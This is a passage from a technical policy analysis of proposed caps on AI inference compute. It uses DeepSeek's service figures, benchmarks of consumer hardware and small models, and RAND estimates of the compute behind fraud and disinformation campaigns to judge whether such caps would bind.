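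Given these difficulties, a first law would probably count computing capacity by cluster. Aguirre leans that way when he converts his thresholds into numbers of chips and applies remote permission to clusters with fast links. The rescinded US executive order of 2023 is a precedent, since it covered data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20 operations per second, as Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. That threshold was for oversight and prohibited nothing, but it equalled Aguirre's starting cap and depended on the hardware's capacity, regardless of its use.

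### From FLOP/s to tokens

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the computation for one token as approximately

2N + 2 × (layers) × (attention dimension) × (context length)

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (its active parameters), and the context is the text it must take into account. The first term counts two FLOP per weight. A model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters therefore needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so each cap sets a maximum token output.

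| Cap (FLOP/s) | Most tokens per second | Answers at once, at 20 tokens a second each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^9 | 50 million |
| 10^18 | 10^7 | 500,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^4 | 500 |

Real output is a good deal lower, partly because the formula's second term grows with the length of the conversation. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers and an attention dimension of 8,000, this term adds about 5% to the computation needed per token at a context length of 5,000 tokens, and nearly doubles it at 100,000.

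A bigger reason is that the model has to read as well as write, and each new token it reads takes about as much arithmetic as one it writes. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects speeds for servers with eight H100 chips. With prompts of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000, a server running the open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B produced about 21,400 tokens a second. With prompts of 20,000 tokens and answers of the same length, it produced only 2,200. Assuming these figures count only the tokens written, adding the prompts brings the totals to about 27,000 tokens a second in the first test and 24,500 in the second, where most of the tokens were read rather than written.

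Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, especially while generating text. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) shows this for a model like DeepSeek's. A provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of them do little for the rest of the day.

### DeepSeek's service as a test

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and has described its own service in unusual detail. It says its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800 chips, in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. In that time, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports the same server counts, citing the company's official account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

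Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the totals, but they are consistent with the speeds it gives for a single server. At those speeds, this much traffic would need about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, which adds up to the reported average. The speeds are also plausible. DeepSeek reports 14,800 output tokens a second per server, while LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 from each eight-chip H100 server, using 2,000-token prompts and SGLang, a program for running language models.

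LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800 at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The 2,224 chips in use at the peak therefore had a combined speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the standard Aguirre suggests, and 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit, which DeepSeek uses for most of the work. By the 16-bit standard, the service used about one forty-fifth of the starting cap but exceeded the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre's reporting duty begins.

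The service did much less arithmetic than this. DeepSeek had stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens, so its models had to process only about 266 billion new ones and write 168 billion. The models use 37 billion of their 671 billion weights for each token, according to the paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Without the term for context length, the total is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the average 16-bit rating. The chips could in theory have written 24 million tokens a second, but they wrote 1.9 million.

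| What the regulator counts | Level at which the cap reaches the service (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| All chips at the peak, 8-bit rating | 4.4 × 10^18 |
| All chips at the peak, 16-bit rating | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Work done by the whole service, daily average | 3.7 × 10^17 |
| One group of 144 chips that writes answers, 16-bit rating | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| One conversation, while the model writes | 1.6 × 10^12 |

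The row for 144 chips reflects how DeepSeek organises its servers. Groups of 32 chips process prompts, groups of 144 generate answers, and each group holds its own copy of the model. If a law treated each group as a separate system, the cap would have to fall about fifteen times lower to restrict the service than if the law counted all the chips together.

The last row slightly understates how much a cap would restrict a conversation under the causal count, because the model needs far more computation per second while it reads the prompt. Reading 5,000 tokens in one second takes 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 16-bit speed of an RTX 4090. Users would first notice a very low cap on single conversations as a delay before answers about long documents.

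### Why growth matters more than the falling cap itself

If the cap shrank threefold a year, it would fall to 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in three and a half years. That would not necessarily restrict a service like DeepSeek's, because the company could use the same improvements in algorithms that led the regulator to lower the cap. If the computation needed for every task also shrank threefold a year, a service with the same quality and number of users would need a third as much computing speed each year as the year before, and would stay at one forty-fifth of the cap.

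The service would reach the cap if its use grew enough. If use doubled every year, this would take about five and a half years, however fast algorithms improved. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect this kind of growth, and compare AI to coal in the 19th century, when more efficient use led people to burn more of it. Better answers would also bring the service closer to the cap if they came from larger models or longer reasoning.

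Uneven progress is also a problem. Gundlach and colleagues' prices imply a 1.2-fold yearly gain for the least demanding level of performance. At that rate, a cap that falls threefold a year would use up DeepSeek's 45-fold margin in about four years, even if its service didn't grow.

### Larger services and a company's own servers

By the same arithmetic, a service with DeepSeek's mix of traffic would reach the starting cap when it generated about 7.6 trillion tokens a day. No company appears to have published a comparable 2026 chip count for a larger service. But the data centre that NVIDIA and Noetra are planning would be illegal under the starting cap if it ran as one cluster and the law counted by cluster, even if it only answered customers' questions.

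At the other end of the market, some companies run an open-weight model for their own staff. A server with eight B200 chips is rated at about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In SemiAnalysis' benchmarks, *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*, each B200 handles 2,701 tokens a second when every user gets text at 59 tokens a second. At that speed, the server could serve roughly 180 to 370 people at once, depending on whether the 2,701 tokens include those the model reads. At 136 tokens a second for each user, it could serve about 15 at most. A cap on each cluster's total computing power would make the server illegal at either speed once the cap fell below 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

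The benchmarks also show that rated speed is only loosely related to output. In the first of these tests, the older H200 handles 422 tokens a second. The B200 handles 6.4 times as many, although its rated speed is only about 2.3 times as high. A company that replaced its H200s with B200s could therefore produce nearly three times as much text under the same allowance.

### The safe harbour runs out before the cap does

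A falling cap would change a service's legal liability well before it made the service illegal. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. Those responsible would then pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could pursue every company responsible for the product, and the companies would settle among themselves who pays. Models within the compute safe harbour, at least ten times below the caps, would face only ordinary fault-based liability.

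This safe harbour is the easiest to claim because a developer only has to supply credible estimates of the training computation and the maximum inference rate. Developers who rely on one of the other safe harbours, for instance because their system is narrow or passive, have to justify that claim in a safety case that an agency or accredited auditor approves.

DeepSeek's service was 4.5 times below the starting limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic when counted by cluster, and only 2.3 times below it in 8-bit. A company in this position could lose the safe harbour because more people signed up, even if its model had not changed. It might still qualify as narrow or passive, but it would have to prove it. That is hard to justify if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous systems. The number of customers would make no difference if computation were counted by causal chain. If the safe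 harbour stayed ten times below a cap that fell threefold a year, it would reach any given rate about two years before the cap did.

### How companies would probably respond

A company close to the limit would presumably first try to do the same work with less computation. Halving a model's active parameters doubles the number of tokens the company can produce under the cap. Aguirre points out that the cost of inference is already pushing companies towards smaller, more specialised models "distilled" from larger ones. A falling cap would speed up this trend. Users would probably notice the switch to smaller models when working on hard problems, but might not when tidying up an email.

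Companies could also move demand away from busy hours, because a cap on rated speed applies to the chips in use at the peak. DeepSeek already offers discounts at night, but even a perfectly even load would have cut its peak by only 18%.

Chip makers would have a reason to design products around the limit, as they already do for export controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800 is a version of the H100 with links between chips slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second "for regulatory compliance". DeepSeek's engineers made up for some of the loss by adding network cards and adapting the model to the hardware. Another chip, the H20, has 15% of the H800's rated speed, yet an eight-chip H20 server in LMSYS's tests generated 5,700 tokens a second, 39% of what DeepSeek reports for an H800 server. The workloads differed, but the H20 seems to generate about two and a half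 times as much text for each unit of rated speed. A cap defined by rated speed would make such chips very attractive, and the regulator would have to lower the cap further to compensate.

Another option is to split a service into separate deployments, each below the cap. Unrelated customers don't need to share a cluster, so this would cost DeepSeek little until the cap fell to the speed of one of its 144-chip groups. Below that, splitting gets expensive because each deployment serves fewer users. DeepSeek's models divide most of their weights among 256 "experts" in each layer and use eight of them for any one token. A chip has to fetch an expert's weights from memory whether one user needs them or hundreds do, so a small deployment spreads each fetch over fewer users. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that such models therefore need many more simultaneous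 users to reach the same economies of scale. Companies might still accept a lot of waste. DeepSeek put the rental cost of its chips at $87,072 a day and its theoretical revenue at $562,027, though it said that actual revenue was much lower.

Aguirre suggests keeping clusters separate with chips that can connect only to an approved list of other chips. He notes that developers need very fast links to train large models. Agents that cooperate by sending each other text can use an ordinary internet connection, since ten thousand of them, each writing 20 tokens a second, produce less than a megabyte of text a second. So splitting up clusters would inconvenience a large chatbot service more than it would a group of agents.

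Companies could also move work to their customers' own devices. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, notes that a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. A company that shipped such a model would no longer need a cluster to serve those customers, and could save its allowance for harder tasks. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers can keep records, refuse requests, fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once and close the account of someone who misuses the model. It loses most of this control when the model runs elsewhere, and some users may then remove the safeguards, as Aguirre expects. Caputo sees an advantage in existing computation thresholds because they put the burden on large companies rather than users. A cap that counts by cluster would gradually push AI use the other way, from large companies' servers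 to users' devices, even if the cap never applied to those devices.

### Would a tool industry still need vast amounts of hardware?

Aguirre doesn't expect caps to shrink the AI business. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he writes that Tool AI "would still be an enormous industry" and that companies would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware to train and run smaller models. They would spend more on making systems better and more varied, and less on making them bigger. He mentions AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth if companies kept refining them.

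This seems right about the total amount of hardware, because the cap limits the size of each system and not the number of systems. A thousand separate services the size of DeepSeek's would need more than two million chips, but none would come near the starting cap. Some of the products he has in mind might have less room under the cap. He favours composite systems made of many parts that people can understand, and because the cap applies to connected models together, all the parts combined would have to fit under it.

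The claim that a cap would not restrict ordinary commercial services is much weaker if the cap has fallen a long way and is counted by cluster. *Beyond Release* recommends eight H200 chips, at about $32,000 each, for running DeepSeek V3. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the server is rated at about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Once the cap fell below that, a company could not legally run the model on this server even for a single customer. The hardware industry might still be vast, but it would sell mostly small machines, and more of the work would happen on customers' own computers. If the same cap were counted by causal chain, the company could keep using the server for all its customers, because no single conversation would come close to the limit.

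## What can ordinary computers and phones already run?

A single gaming graphics card can already run open-weight models that score about as well on standard tests as the world's best models did six to twelve months earlier. Phones run much smaller models, which handle many routine requests but do badly on long tasks with many steps. Gaming cards and phones both use only a small part of their rated speed when writing an answer for one person, because they spend most of the time waiting for data from memory.

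### One gaming card against the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models of each period with the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card. To estimate how large a model such a card can hold, its researchers assumed 4-bit weights, which take about 0.54 bytes each in practice. They set aside about 2 gigabytes for other software and 6.6 for the intermediate results that a model stores while it handles 8,000 tokens of text. This gave a limit of about 28 billion weights for NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which has 32.

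They then fitted one trend line to the scores of the leading small models and another to those of the leading models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
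| LM Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

For example, Qwen3 30B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

The index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the table has fewer than four independent results. The lag is roughly seven months on exams and twelve months on LM Arena, which uses ratings from users. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, although small models were also improving faster there than frontier models, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

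The size limit depends on how much text the model handles. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens before they finish, and the stored intermediate results then take about 15 gigabytes. That would leave room for only about 25 billion weights on the RTX 5090. Users can exceed the limit by keeping part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but answers are slower.

### The gap in 2026

That comparison ends in August 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a newer one for open-weight models of any size, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had changed little.

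The data for May 2026 also include a model small enough for a gaming card, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 141.6 in January 2025, and its o3 scored 147.3 that April. The frontier had therefore passed Qwen 3.5 Flash's level about ten months before its release, which is within the earlier range of six to twelve months. This is only one model, and its score has a wide uncertainty interval, from 141 to 151. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy on a home computer would probably do slightly worse.

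On these figures, open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, and those that fit on a gaming card trail by about six months more. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That result is for models of any size, so a model that fits on a gaming card is presumably further behind.

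Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier abilities are likely to become "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". This is slightly stronger than its numbers support, given the lag of more than twelve months on LM Arena and the warning about benchmark tuning. But even a two-year lag would be much shorter than the 4.5 to 8.5 years that a cap starting at 10^20 FLOP/s would take to reach a gaming card.

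The difference arises because today's frontier models need far less than 10^20 FLOP/s to answer one person. DeepSeek's models needed about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per conversation while generating text. A falling cap holds back only abilities that need more computation than it allows. Any ability that needs less can spread to home computers once developers fit it into a small enough model.

### How many everyday requests can a local model answer?

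In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of people's ordinary use a local model could take over, which test scores don't show. They used about a million requests. Roughly half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT. Nearly all the others were reasoning questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,000 came from two exam-style benchmarks.

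The researchers gave the requests to more than 20 local models, which they defined as having at most 20 billion active parameters. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and the local model passed if it won or tied. For the other questions, it had to give the correct answer.

The study's headline result is that local models can handle 88.7% of requests. A request counts towards this figure if any of the 20-odd models handled it successfully, so to match it a user would need all of them and would have to know which one to use for each request. Counting this way can also produce a high figure by luck. One of the exams offers ten options per question, and if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time.

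The results for single models are more useful. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did best, averaging 71.4%. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 14, 8 and 4 billion weights, scored 60.0%, 57.5% and 49.6%. These averages count the four sets of questions equally, so the two exams make up half the result although they supplied less than 4% of the requests. The ChatGPT prompts alone are probably the best guide to everyday use, and GPT-OSS-120B passed on 88.9% of them. It answered 64.9% of the reasoning questions correctly.

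Progress was fast. The best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of requests, and the best of 2024 handled 48.7%.

Several features of the study make local models look better than they would in use. Every request was a single message, and the ChatGPT prompts were all in English. A local model that ties with Qwen3-235B can still trail frontier models, since Qwen3-235B averaged 71.8% on the questions with known answers while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 77.9%. GPT-OSS-120B needs about 63 gigabytes of memory, far more than a typical laptop has. The share of reasoning questions that at least one local model could answer is 88.3% in the main text but 63.0% in an appendix, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

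So by late 2025 a model running on an expensive laptop could probably answer most one-off questions about as well as a good large model. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper, argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal assistant does, such as scheduling, summarising and operating other programs. It cites a model with 4 billion weights that did about as well on tests of tool use and finding information as DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion. The paper acknowledges that small models are still substantially worse at open-ended science, programming from vague instructions, and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

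Small models can do especially well when developers train them for one job. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights, tuned to pick out relationships between things mentioned in a text, rivalled frontier models that had not been tuned for the task. The small models run on an ordinary desktop computer. A company that needs one narrow task done many times may therefore have little use for a large model.

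### How a large model's abilities reach a small machine

Developers use three main techniques to run more capable AI on small machines. The first is distillation, in which they collect a large model's answers to many questions and train a small model to produce similar ones. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a preprint on the governance of local AI, describes how DeepSeek used output from R1 to train existing Llama and Qwen models that were small enough to run locally.

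Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, can improve the small model's scores. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen model with 33 billion weights scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 62% four months later. Somebody still has to train the large model in a data centre, but many small models can then learn from its output. This is why Aguirre's training cap counts the computation behind any larger model that supplied examples.

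Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The weights become less precise, so the model makes more mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and found that each halving lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On a set of graduate-level questions, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52.0% at 8 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits.

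This is usually worthwhile. At 4 bits, the 14-billion-weight model takes about 7 gigabytes and scored 49.0%. The 4-billion-weight model takes 8 gigabytes at 16 bits and scored 48.5%, so the larger model did at least as well in slightly less space.

The third technique is to build models that use only a small share of their weights for each token, as DeepSeek's models do with their "experts". The machine still has to store every weight, but it reads and multiplies far fewer of them. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion per token. *AI Goes Off the Grid* explains that some programs keep the less-used weights in a computer's cheap ordinary memory and load only part of the model onto the graphics card.

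A distilled model or one with few active parameters needs fewer FLOP per token, so both techniques contribute to the efficiency gain that a falling cap in FLOP/s has to offset. Quantisation leaves the number of operations about the same but lets a machine hold a better model and run it faster. A regulator who looked only at FLOP per token would miss that improvement.

### Laptop and phone models in 2026

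*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that runs acceptably on the most expensive MacBook Pro. From May 2024 to May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The improvement is large and came mostly from better models. The article describes it as intelligence growing 4.7-fold, but a model that scores 40 on the index isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 20.

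The table lists some of the strongest models in the article. The last column is twice the number of active parameters, by the rule of two FLOP per weight.

| Model | Weights, total and active | Memory for the weights | Index score | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion | 81 GB | 47 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion, all active | 15 GB | 46 | 5.4 × 10^10 |
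| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion | 19 GB | 43 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion, all active | 17 GB | 39 | 6.2 × 10^10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion, 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 33 | 1.0 × 10^10 |

These scores can't be compared with those in Epoch AI's gaming-card comparison, which used an earlier version of the index. They come from full-precision copies on servers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy on a laptop loses one to three points, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits on a laptop only if most of its weights are reduced to about 2 bits, loses slightly more.

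Three of the five models would fit on an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 at the time of Epoch AI's comparison. One of them, Qwen3.6 27B, is one point below the top score. On this index, at least, the card can run a model almost as good as the best one that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop.

The models' scores have almost no relation to the FLOP they use per token. Qwen3.6 35B A3B uses about a tenth as many FLOP per token as Gemma 4 31B and scores four points higher. A regulator who knew only how fast a machine was computing could not tell how good its answers were.

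The evidence for phones is weaker. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with everything else on the phone, so a 4-bit model with 8 billion weights is probably close to the largest it can hold. Tunguz (2026), in *Pocket Power*, claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, which was state of the art 23 months earlier. If so, phones lag about twice as far behind the frontier as gaming cards do. But Tunguz is an investor writing on his own blog, and his comparison appears to rest on benchmark scores, so Epoch AI's warning about tuning applies to it too.

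### Why memory usually sets the speed

Like the DGX Spark, a phone has to read every active weight from memory for each token it writes. Suppose it runs a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, which take up 4 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 80 gigabytes a second, the phone can read all the weights 20 times a second, so it writes at most 20 tokens a second.

Each token takes two FLOP per weight, or 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP in total. At 20 tokens a second, the phone performs 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is about 1% of its chip's rating if the rating is 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the round number assumed earlier for a phone.

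This is because the chip does very little work on each weight it receives. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, which need four operations in total, but the chip could do about 375 operations in the time the memory takes to deliver that byte. Doubling the memory speed would therefore double the output, while a chip with twice the rated speed wouldn't increase it.

Reported speeds mostly fit this account. The iPhone 16 Pro's memory delivers 60 gigabytes a second, which would limit the same model to 15 tokens a second. *Beyond Scaling* gives 30 to 80 tokens a second for current laptop and phone chips, which is plausible for smaller models or faster memory. A MacBook Pro whose memory delivers 546 gigabytes a second could run a model that reads 40 gigabytes per token at no more than about 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation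 gives a limit of about 200 tokens a second, but the article reports only 40 to 60. Other delays evidently matter more when a model reads few weights per token. Long texts also reduce speed, by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens according to the article.

A cap of 10^13 FLOP/s on rated speed would make the phone in this example illegal even if its owner never ran a model on it. The same cap on the speed actually used would allow the phone to write answers at its full 20 tokens a second, which is about a thirtieth of the cap. If the cap started at 10^20 FLOP/s and memory got faster by a factor of 1.3 each year, as the earlier calculation assumed for chips, a cap on speed used would reach the phone in about 14 years with g = 3 and 7.6 years with g = 10, compared with 11 and 5.9 years for a cap on rated speed.

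Like the Spark, the phone comes much closer to its rated speed when reading a prompt than when writing. Reading a 2,000-token prompt takes 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP, or about a second at the rated speed. If a cap limited the speed actually used to 10^12 FLOP/s, the phone would still write at its normal pace, but its user would wait 32 seconds for the first word.

Memory is also why the best models don't yet run at home. A gaming card that can do 10^15 FLOP/s does arithmetic hundreds of times faster than is needed to generate DeepSeek R1's replies in a single conversation. But R1's 671 billion weights would take about 335 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than ten times what the card holds. Everyday machines already do arithmetic fast enough to run very large models for one person, and a limit on FLOP/s would not account for memory, their main constraint.

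### Long tasks

Small models are much further behind when a task takes many steps. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared small and frontier models as agents that type commands into a computer to fix software, configure systems or process data. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 such tasks, the best frontier systems succeed 87.4% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the best models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

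Errors add up over a long task, which probably explains part of the gap. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task only 8% of the time. Two models that seem almost equally good at answering single questions can therefore differ greatly as agents.

Suvarna and colleagues found that small models fail in mostly the same ways as GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model they used to represent the frontier. All the models repeated steps, ignored parts of their instructions and checked their work poorly, but the small ones did so more often.

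Extra attempts nearly doubled the share of tasks solved by Tmax-9B, a small model that its developers trained for this kind of work. In the researchers' own runs, it solved 31.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 61.8% at least once in 32 attempts, almost equal to GLM-5.2's 62.3% on a single attempt. This supports Ord's point that a slow machine can compensate by running longer.

To benefit from repeated attempts, someone has to know which one worked. The benchmark has an automatic test for every task, but most real tasks don't. When the researchers took 32 attempts by another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and had the same model pick the best, the chosen attempt was correct on 35.8% of tasks. A perfect judge would have reached 56.2%, and GLM-5.2 reached 44.0%. Small models are therefore more useful for long tasks that a program can check, such as code with good tests, than for tasks that need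 judgement at the end.

They are also bad at predicting when they will fail. On average, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success on these tasks by 41 percentage points, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2. On one task, Qwen estimated an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts. A company that wanted to run easy tasks on customers' devices and send hard ones to its servers could not rely on the small model to sort them.

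The study doesn't cover models of 27 to 35 billion weights, which fit on a gaming card and may well do better. It also doesn't establish how many attempts a home user could run, but the memory calculation suggests a fairly high number. A machine that runs 32 attempts side by side can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, if it has enough memory for the intermediate results. In the phone example, this would raise the speed used from 3.2 × 10^11 to about 10^13 FLOP/s, still a third of the chip's rating, and total output could rise almost 32-fold. A phone probably lacks the memory for this, but a desktop computer with a small model may have enough.

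Unlike a cap on rated speed, a cap on speed used could slow this down without affecting someone who is just chatting with the same model. But the user could still run the attempts one after another. If each attempt took 50,000 tokens at 20 tokens a second, all 32 would finish in about 22 hours.

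## Could a very low cap separate dangerous use from ordinary use?

A very low cap almost certainly could not separate fraud and disinformation from ordinary use. These campaigns need about as much computing speed as one person chatting with a model, so a cap low enough to stop them would stop ordinary use too. A cap has a better chance against very large or very fast groups of AI agents, which need far more computation than anything an individual does at home, but only until an everyday machine can run such a group. For a gaming card, that could take anywhere from no time to about eight and a half years, depending mostly on how many agents it takes to be dangerous.

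### Puri's measurements

The most detailed evidence comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Puri argues that rules aimed at large-scale computation, such as training thresholds and export controls on chips, miss the harm that small models can do.

He first measured how quickly the models that reach a given score are shrinking. He downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's results on six tests. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them were below. For an average of 35%, compared with 52% for the best model on the leaderboard, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

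A model with a tenth of the weights needs about a tenth of the FLOP per token, so this would match the fast case of g = 10. But it probably overstates the gain, because the measure also falls when people upload many variants of small models, even if the smallest model that reaches the score stays the same size. A small model can also lose some of its advantage by writing longer answers. Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of a whole test and found a gain of at most 1.9-fold a year for all open-weight models.

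Puri then estimated the computation behind four types of harmful campaign: disinformation, e-mail fraud, fraud with cloned voices, and extortion with fake images. He based the size of each campaign on past cases and measured how much computation small open-weight models used to produce the text, sound or images. His simulations varied the length of the texts, the time available and the size of the language model, from 2 to 30 billion weights. He raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for steps he had left out, such as background research or long reasoning, and lowered the lower estimates tenfold in case attackers used more efficient software.

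For each campaign, most of the resulting range was within the speed of a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or a single Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimates.

Puri also asked whether a government could lower its thresholds until they covered these campaigns. He estimated the computation behind five legitimate workloads and reports that each needed more than any of the campaigns. If his estimates are right, lowering the limit would block all five workloads before it blocked any of the campaigns.

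### The workload figures

The study's appendix doesn't support such a clean ordering. The table's totals for legitimate workloads come from the appendix. The campaign totals come from applying the rule of two FLOP per weight to Puri's inputs. They include only the tokens the language model writes, without his tenfold adjustments, and omit the image campaign because the rule doesn't apply to image generation.

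| Use | Total (FLOP) | Time | Average speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 | 15 to 30 days | 4 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^11 |
| E-mail fraud | 10^15 to 8 × 10^17 | 15 to 30 days | 4 × 10^8 to 6 × 10^11 |
| Voice fraud, one spoken reply | 4 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^12 | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^12 |
| Transcribing calls, 20 staff | 10^13 to 10^14 | 8 hours | 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^9 |
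| Screening e-mail, 1,000 staff | 10^14 to 10^15 | 8 hours | 3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^10 |
| Object recognition in one car | 10^16 to 10^17 | 4 hours | 7 × 10^11 to 7 × 10^12 |
| Predicting 559 protein structures | 10^17 to 10^18 | no figure | no figure |
| Training a recommendation system | 10^18 to 10^19 | no figure | no figure |

Transcribing a day of calls takes at most a hundredth of the computation in the smallest version of the disinformation campaign, and screening a day of e-mail takes at most a tenth. Only the training run clearly takes more computation than all the campaigns in the table. The range for protein prediction overlaps with the largest of them.

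Some of the workload figures also look wrong. For e-mail screening, Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 e-mails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens, but the product is 10 million. With the 500-million-weight model he assumes, screening would take 10^16 FLOP, about the same as the smallest disinformation campaign. The transcription figure, which implies 17 to 170 million FLOP per second of speech, is probably too low. He used OpenAI's Whisper, whose smallest version has 39 million weights and so needs about 78 million FLOP for each token it writes, plus the computation to process the sound.

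One of Puri's workloads, the recommendation system, is a training run, so an inference cap wouldn't apply to it. The totals for the others depend on how much work Puri chose to count. A call centre with 2,000 staff would need a hundred times as much computation as one with 20, and driving for a month would need far more than driving for four hours.

The study shows that the amounts of computation used by ordinary work and harmful campaigns overlap heavily, so a cap could not separate the two. It does not establish that ordinary work needs more computation than harmful campaigns.

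### Why a speed limit would hurt ordinary users first

Puri's conclusion that ordinary work would suffer first is probably still right, but for a different reason. An inference cap limits speed, and a disinformation campaign can run slowly. The simulated campaign writes 2.5 to 10 million tokens over 15 to 30 days, or one to eight tokens a second. Aguirre treats about seven tokens a second as human speed. If a cap on the speed actually used were low enough to prevent the campaign, it would also keep one person from chatting with the same model at a normal pace.

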